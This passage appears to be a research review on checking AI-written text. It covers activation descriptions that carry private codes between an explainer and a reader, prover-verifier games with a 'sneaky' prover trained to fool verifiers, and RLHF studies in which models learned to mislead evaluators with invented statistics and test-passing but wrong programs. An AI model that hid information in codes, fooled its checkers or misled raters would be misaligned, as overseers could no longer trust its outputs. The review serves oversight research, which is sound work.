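A claim is grounded if Δ exceeds a threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. At 0.02 the share was 4.2%, and at 0.10 it was 1.6%. The reader could therefore rebuild the activations well even though most of the details had almost no effect on its output.

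The measured grounding depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68.4% of the time and often also rewrote the text around the claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The 2% figure is a lower bound because the score is not very sensitive. In Dingeto's control, the activation definitely contained a topic, but the score recovered it only 28% of the time. If flips missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This is only an illustration because the two tests differ, but the share could be several times higher and still be small.

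Changing the whole description showed what the reader did depend on.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.70 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reader needs the content words but not their exact form, which suggests that it mostly uses the general meaning. One reason may be that the activation contains few specifics. Probes (simple linear decoders fitted to activations) recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. Any details an explainer adds that the activation doesn't contain are guesses.

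Having a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because mostly true descriptions were rare. Dingeto also found a substitute for the flip test that doesn't need a model to write the edits. It masks the words of a claim with neutral filler and scores the text again, and it almost always agreed with the flip test about which claims were grounded.

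### Private codes in synthetic stories

Nobody has a full list of true facts against which to check a description of a real activation. So Dingeto built small models of invented stories about a person, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the first three facts and before the last two, so it cannot contain the last two. Dingeto then trained an explainer and a reader together, following the structure of the released method.

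In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and she later juggled and found a bead. The description of the activation scored 0.94, and the table lists its five claims.

| Claim in the description | True? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The person is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at a market | No | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

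The reader relied on three false claims and barely on the true one. The claim about painting can't be a misreading of the activation, because the story had not reached that point. The pair had used an otherwise purposeless word to carry information, much like the dog in the captions.

Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, three with this kind of story and two with stories set in a marketplace. For the kinds of fact that carried a code, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

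Dingeto then replaced the reader with an independent one. On the facts that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, whereas a reader that was simply worse would have lost them too. Another independent reader, trained on differently phrased descriptions with the facts in a different order, gave nearly the same result.

### Why the two results are compatible

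Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden encoding, while Dingeto found private codes in every synthetic run. Part of the difference comes from the tests. The synthetic codes were in the content, so paraphrasing "She is at a market" as "She is in a marketplace" would probably not expose them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report flipping claims or using a reader trained independently of the pair.

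The systems also differed. Each synthetic story had five facts drawn from short lists of possible words, so a pair could easily give "market" a new meaning. The explainers for the Claude models wrote several paragraphs about varied text, where established English usage made it harder for any new convention to take hold.

The evidence from the released Qwen NLA largely agrees. Paraphrasing kept 89% of the score, consistent with the tests on the Claude NLAs. Few specific claims were grounded, so few can have carried a code by themselves, unless the flip test missed most of those that did. Lek and colleagues also provide evidence that much of the useful information is public. A separate language model that read only the Qwen NLA's descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 98% of the time, although the text didn't support most of the claims.

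Given these results, the main known problem in the released NLA is false details that its reader ignores, but the NLA could still be using a private code. Lek and colleagues' reader shows that the text contains public information, but the trained reader may use other information too. Dingeto doesn't report replacing the trained reader with an independent one for this NLA. That test would be harder to run here than on the stories, because an independent reader needs accurate descriptions to learn from, and nobody has these for real activations. The NLA that began with deliberately false summaries would be a good one to test, since its descriptions stayed almost entirely false.

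### Training the explained model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to improve the explainer by rewarding grounded claims. The explainer's reward rose, but the share of grounded claims in the independent audit stayed between 2.0% and 2.5% at the same threshold. The explainer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. Dingeto also trained the explained model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information that probes could previously read, because the easiest way to make an activation match an incomplete reconstruction is to discard what the reconstruction lacks.

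The method that worked, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), also changes the explained model, but it uses outside facts as the target. During training, simple linear predictors read the model's activation and try to identify chosen content, such as the place in a story or whether a certain word occurred recently. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

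where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and w sets the balance. The predictors read the activation directly, so there is no text between them and the model in which a code could develop. After training, Dingeto discards them and fits new probes, so that the test doesn't depend on predictors that the model had adapted to.

In the synthetic stories, the new probes read all the chosen content correctly in all five runs. The text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). New explainers trained on these models produced explanations that gave the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private codes developed in any run. The explanations still included made-up claims about later events in the story, but the reader no longer depended on them.

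This also made the descriptions checkable. Dingeto used probes to flag claims that contradicted a confident reading of the activation. In one run with the ordinary model, every flag was correct, but the probes caught only 27 of 733 false claims about facts that the activation could contain. They were too uncertain to judge 63% of all claims about such facts. With RECAP, the probes could judge every such claim, and none was false.

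The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto continued its training with 64 chosen words.

| Measure on Pythia-160M | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well probes detect the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of the explainer's stated words that are true | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| How well a probe separates the explainer's true and false claims (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |

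RECAP made the words easy for a probe to read. Even when descriptions had been edited to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe detected those claims with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. But more than half of the words the explainer stated were still wrong. The share of grounded words was also 33 percentage points above the share of true ones, compared with 42 points under ordinary training, so some wording was still grounded but false. Dingeto concludes that at this scale people should rely on the probe more than on the description.

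For 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity, the effective number of next tokens the model is choosing between. The 95% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity. With the larger set, the predictors could also do well by always answering "absent", because most of the words are absent from any given passage. New probes then found nothing readable. Giving rare and common cases equal weight fixed this.

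RECAP has to be part of the explained model's training and can't be added to a frozen model. When Dingeto continued training without the predictors, most of the improvement was gone after 250 steps, though using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP didn't help with words outside the chosen set, where its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.70 for ordinary training.

This last restriction means that RECAP can verify claims only about content somebody chose before training, so it can't confirm an unexpected discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues value NLAs for such discoveries, because investigators often begin with only vague ideas about what a model is doing. For example, the descriptions mentioned Russian before anyone had thought to look for it. RECAP also shows only that the content is present in the activation. When Dingeto altered the activation directly, the model's behaviour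 barely changed, so a description can be correct about something the model stores but hardly uses.

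## Keeping a human check on text written for models

Probes and independent readers can test thousands of claims, but they are models too and may make the same mistakes as the explainer. A person eventually has to compare the text with the source. How well that works depends on what the person receives along with the text. Experiments with people suggest that it also depends on what the explainer's training rewarded.

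### What a person needs

To check a text written for a model, a person needs access to its source, or at least a way to run experiments on it. The text also has to break down into claims small enough to judge. "A girl in a green coat stands under a bare tree" makes claims about the coat's colour and where the girl stands, and a checker can mark each one right or wrong. "The scene suggests loneliness" is too vague to mark. Linking each claim to its evidence, for example with a box drawn around the kite in a picture, saves the checker from searching the whole source. The checker should also know which claims the model relied on, because there is rarely time to check them all. Flipping claims can show this for any kind of text, since it requires only the model that reads it, but the other needs are harder to meet for some texts than for others.

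| What a person needs | Caption | Explanation of a model's behaviour | Description of an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | The image | The model's outputs, if the person can run it on new inputs | A list of numbers, plus the text the model was reading |
| Claims small enough to judge | Most claims about visible things | Claims that imply a particular output | Claims about the text, but few about plans or beliefs |
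| A pointer to the evidence | A region of the image | An altered input that would test the claim | A position in the text, which doesn't show what the activation represents |

Even when a claim is about behaviour, deciding what it implies takes care. Chen and colleagues describe an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought it implied an answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, because it showed how to decide such questions, while others thought it didn't. The researchers therefore told people to judge only what the explanation logically entailed, and accepted only those who got at least 9 of 11 practice questions right.

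Claims about a model's internal state are the hardest to check because we can observe the state only through other instruments and experiments, which also need interpreting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for support from independent methods. They replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the English prompt that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian, and the model still answered in Russian. This rules out "vodka" as the only cause, but it doesn't establish that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, as the descriptions suggested.

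People may also need help with claims they could check in principle. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that checking can be mentally demanding, and that interfaces with warnings or a step-by-step audit often improve error detection. Model-written critiques can also help. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw such critiques. A critique shows people where to look, but they still have to check whether it is right.

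### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

Explainers can also learn to write text that is easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions to problems, and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this game on grade-school mathematics and then tested the solutions on people.

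Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the correct answer to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score from 0 to 1. A prover π is perfectly checkable if, for every problem x and every rival prover π′ of the same kind,

$$c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$$

The first condition requires the prover to be right and the verifier to accept its solutions. The second requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution, including those written to fool it. Training only approximates this, in repeated rounds:

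1. A verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, on problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for convincing solutions that are correct, and the sneaky role for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions join the training data for the next round's verifier, so that old tricks stop working.

V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the average score of its group. If V′ is at or below 0, the reward is −1 in either role. If V′ is above 0, the helpful role's reward is V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for a wrong one, and the sneaky role's is the reverse. For example, if four solutions have V′ of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the first is correct, the rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1 for the helpful role and −2, 1, −1 and −1 for the sneaky role.

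Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the verifier in the main experiment had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. In the human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements in total. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and were not told whether their judgements were right. About a third of the problems in each round were left out because a prover always or never solved them.

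OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that when training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking them as when checking less optimised solutions. When the model was trained with the prover-verifier game, people checked its solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

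Training with the game improved performance only about half as much as training on correctness alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model solved about 60% of the benchmark problems instead of 80%.

The evidence from deliberately wrong solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot with only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds, which may mean that errors hidden from the verifier are also harder for people to find, but practice or fatigue could have affected the result. Both experiments also used a single set of easy problems with known answers.

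Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a solution that people can check from an account of how the model reached its answer. A model could guess the answer and then write a proof that people can check. This training therefore helps people judge whether an answer is correct, but doesn't make the text a faithful explanation of how the model reached it.

### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator turns its solution into a form a verifier can check. The solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, but they acknowledge this may be partly because its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof.

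Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of translations did. This is a much weaker standard than matching the solver's reasoning. The translator must also write proofs for the solver's wrong answers. The penalty for such a proof is 2 if it is less convincing than the average of its group of four. If it is more convincing, the penalty is its normalised score, which cannot exceed about 1.73. The reward therefore still favours convincing proofs of wrong answers, and only retraining the verifier counters this. The solutions became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

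Using a translator at least avoids pressuring the solver to write reasoning that pleases a reader. OpenAI similarly aims to keep automated graders from seeing models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that models aren't rewarded for how that reasoning reads to a grader. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent models for which this failed in some of the training.

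### Training on human approval

Rewarding text that people approve of can have the opposite effect from the prover-verifier game. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an automatic score is used in place of human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

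The 35 people who evaluated the answers had three minutes for each. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements in error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
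| Questions, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators were less accurate than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

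The trained models became better at defending errors. One supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Their programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluators' first test.

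In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that flaws in the training produced much of this effect. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story they were about. The model in training saw only a short piece of the story, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead.

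Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team had defended limiting the information as realistic, since human judges also work with only part of it. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the errors that remain at 72% accuracy.

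The criticism weakens the case that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But it also shows what can happen when a model is rewarded for the approval of a reader who can't see the source. Any reader who is given only the text and asked whether it is convincing is in the same position. The invented statistics did mislead people, whatever caused the model to write them.

More recent evidence also suggests that better models don't automatically write text that is easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether a model's justification helps a rater judge if the answer is correct. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger model size and further training greatly improved accuracy but didn't make the justifications more helpful, and sometimes made them less helpful, especially for wrong answers. Most of the raters were models, though a small human study supported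 their use.

### When a model can stand in for a person

A weaker model can't stand in for people if it is too weak for the task. When predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the older GPT-3 model tested by Chen and colleagues agreed with people at only 0.058, close to chance. In the prover-verifier game, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to unstable training and nearly unreadable solutions. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute showed training patterns similar to one another, but the smallest and largest verifiers might have worked with other settings. These ratios may not apply to other tasks.

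A verifier model used in place of a human checker can also make mistakes that no person would. One verifier gave a high score to a wrong solution that counted 14 days between 1 November and 28 February.

A verifier may learn to recognise who wrote a solution instead of whether it is correct. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's mostly wrong, so the verifier can use any difference in style to guess whether a solution is correct. In the first round, a very small model could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round it did little better than guessing, so the verifier could no longer rely on such differences. With another reward, which gave a fixed penalty whenever a solution didn't suit the prover's role, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. Testing whether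 a small model can tell the sources apart takes little compute and is worth doing wherever true and false texts come from different models.

Agreement with people isn't enough either. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues chose a reward that imitated human evaluators, who mostly wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, nearly as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). But it also reproduced the weakness of hurried evaluation, so the trained model learned to write programs that pass simple tests.

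A model can fairly stand in for a human reader if it has the same access to the source as that person would, and if people have confirmed its judgements on texts from the end of training, including false ones. To detect private codes, it should also have had no earlier exposure to the explainer's texts. A prover-verifier game deliberately breaks this last rule, because its verifier has to train on the prover's misleading solutions. Known correct answers protect the game, but descriptions of activations have no such answers to check against.

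### How many claims to check

Even a good stand-in leaves a need for some human checks, and a random sample can limit how many. Suppose an auditor draws 100 claims at random from a large set of captions, checks each against its image and finds none false. If a share p of all the claims were false, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

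$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

If an auditor checks 100 randomly sampled claims and finds none false, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of all the claims are false. One false claim among the 100 would raise that bound to 4.7%. To bring it below 1%, the auditor would have to check 299 claims and find none false.

The bound applies only to the set from which the claims were sampled. If they came from captions of photographs, it doesn't cover captions of charts, and it doesn't cover the captioner after another week of training. The claims should also come from many captions, because errors within one caption often have a common cause. With activation descriptions, the auditor can sample only claims that someone can check, so the bound excludes most claims about what the model plans or believes.

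The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim. If the auditor misses a share m of them, the bound becomes 0.0295/(1 − m). This is 5.9% if the auditor misses half, and 9.9% at the 70.2% rate at which Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers in their worst case. An auditor who checks single claims without a time limit should miss fewer. The auditor can estimate m by planting known false claims in the sample and counting how many the checkers miss.

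The overall error rate can be low even when many of the claims that decide the reader's answer are false, because such claims may be rare. In Dingeto's audit of a released NLA, flipping a claim clearly changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of specific claims. If 200 of 10,000 claims are decisive and half of those are false, while all the others are true, the overall error rate is only 1%.

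| Sample | False claims in the set sampled | Claims checked | Chance of finding no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all 10,000 claims | 100 (1%) | 100 | About 36% |
| From the 200 decisive claims | 100 (50%) | 20 | Less than 1 in a million |

The larger sample contains only two decisive claims on average. More than a third of the time, the auditor would find no false claims in it and would conclude that the error rate is at most 3%. That bound would be correct for the whole set, where only 1% of the claims are false, but it would hide that half of the decisive claims are false. Checking twenty decisive claims would almost certainly reveal the problem.

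The auditor still needs the general sample, because people may read and act on claims that the reader model doesn't use. A different reader model may use different claims, so if the model is replaced, the auditor needs to identify the decisive claims again and draw a new sample from them.
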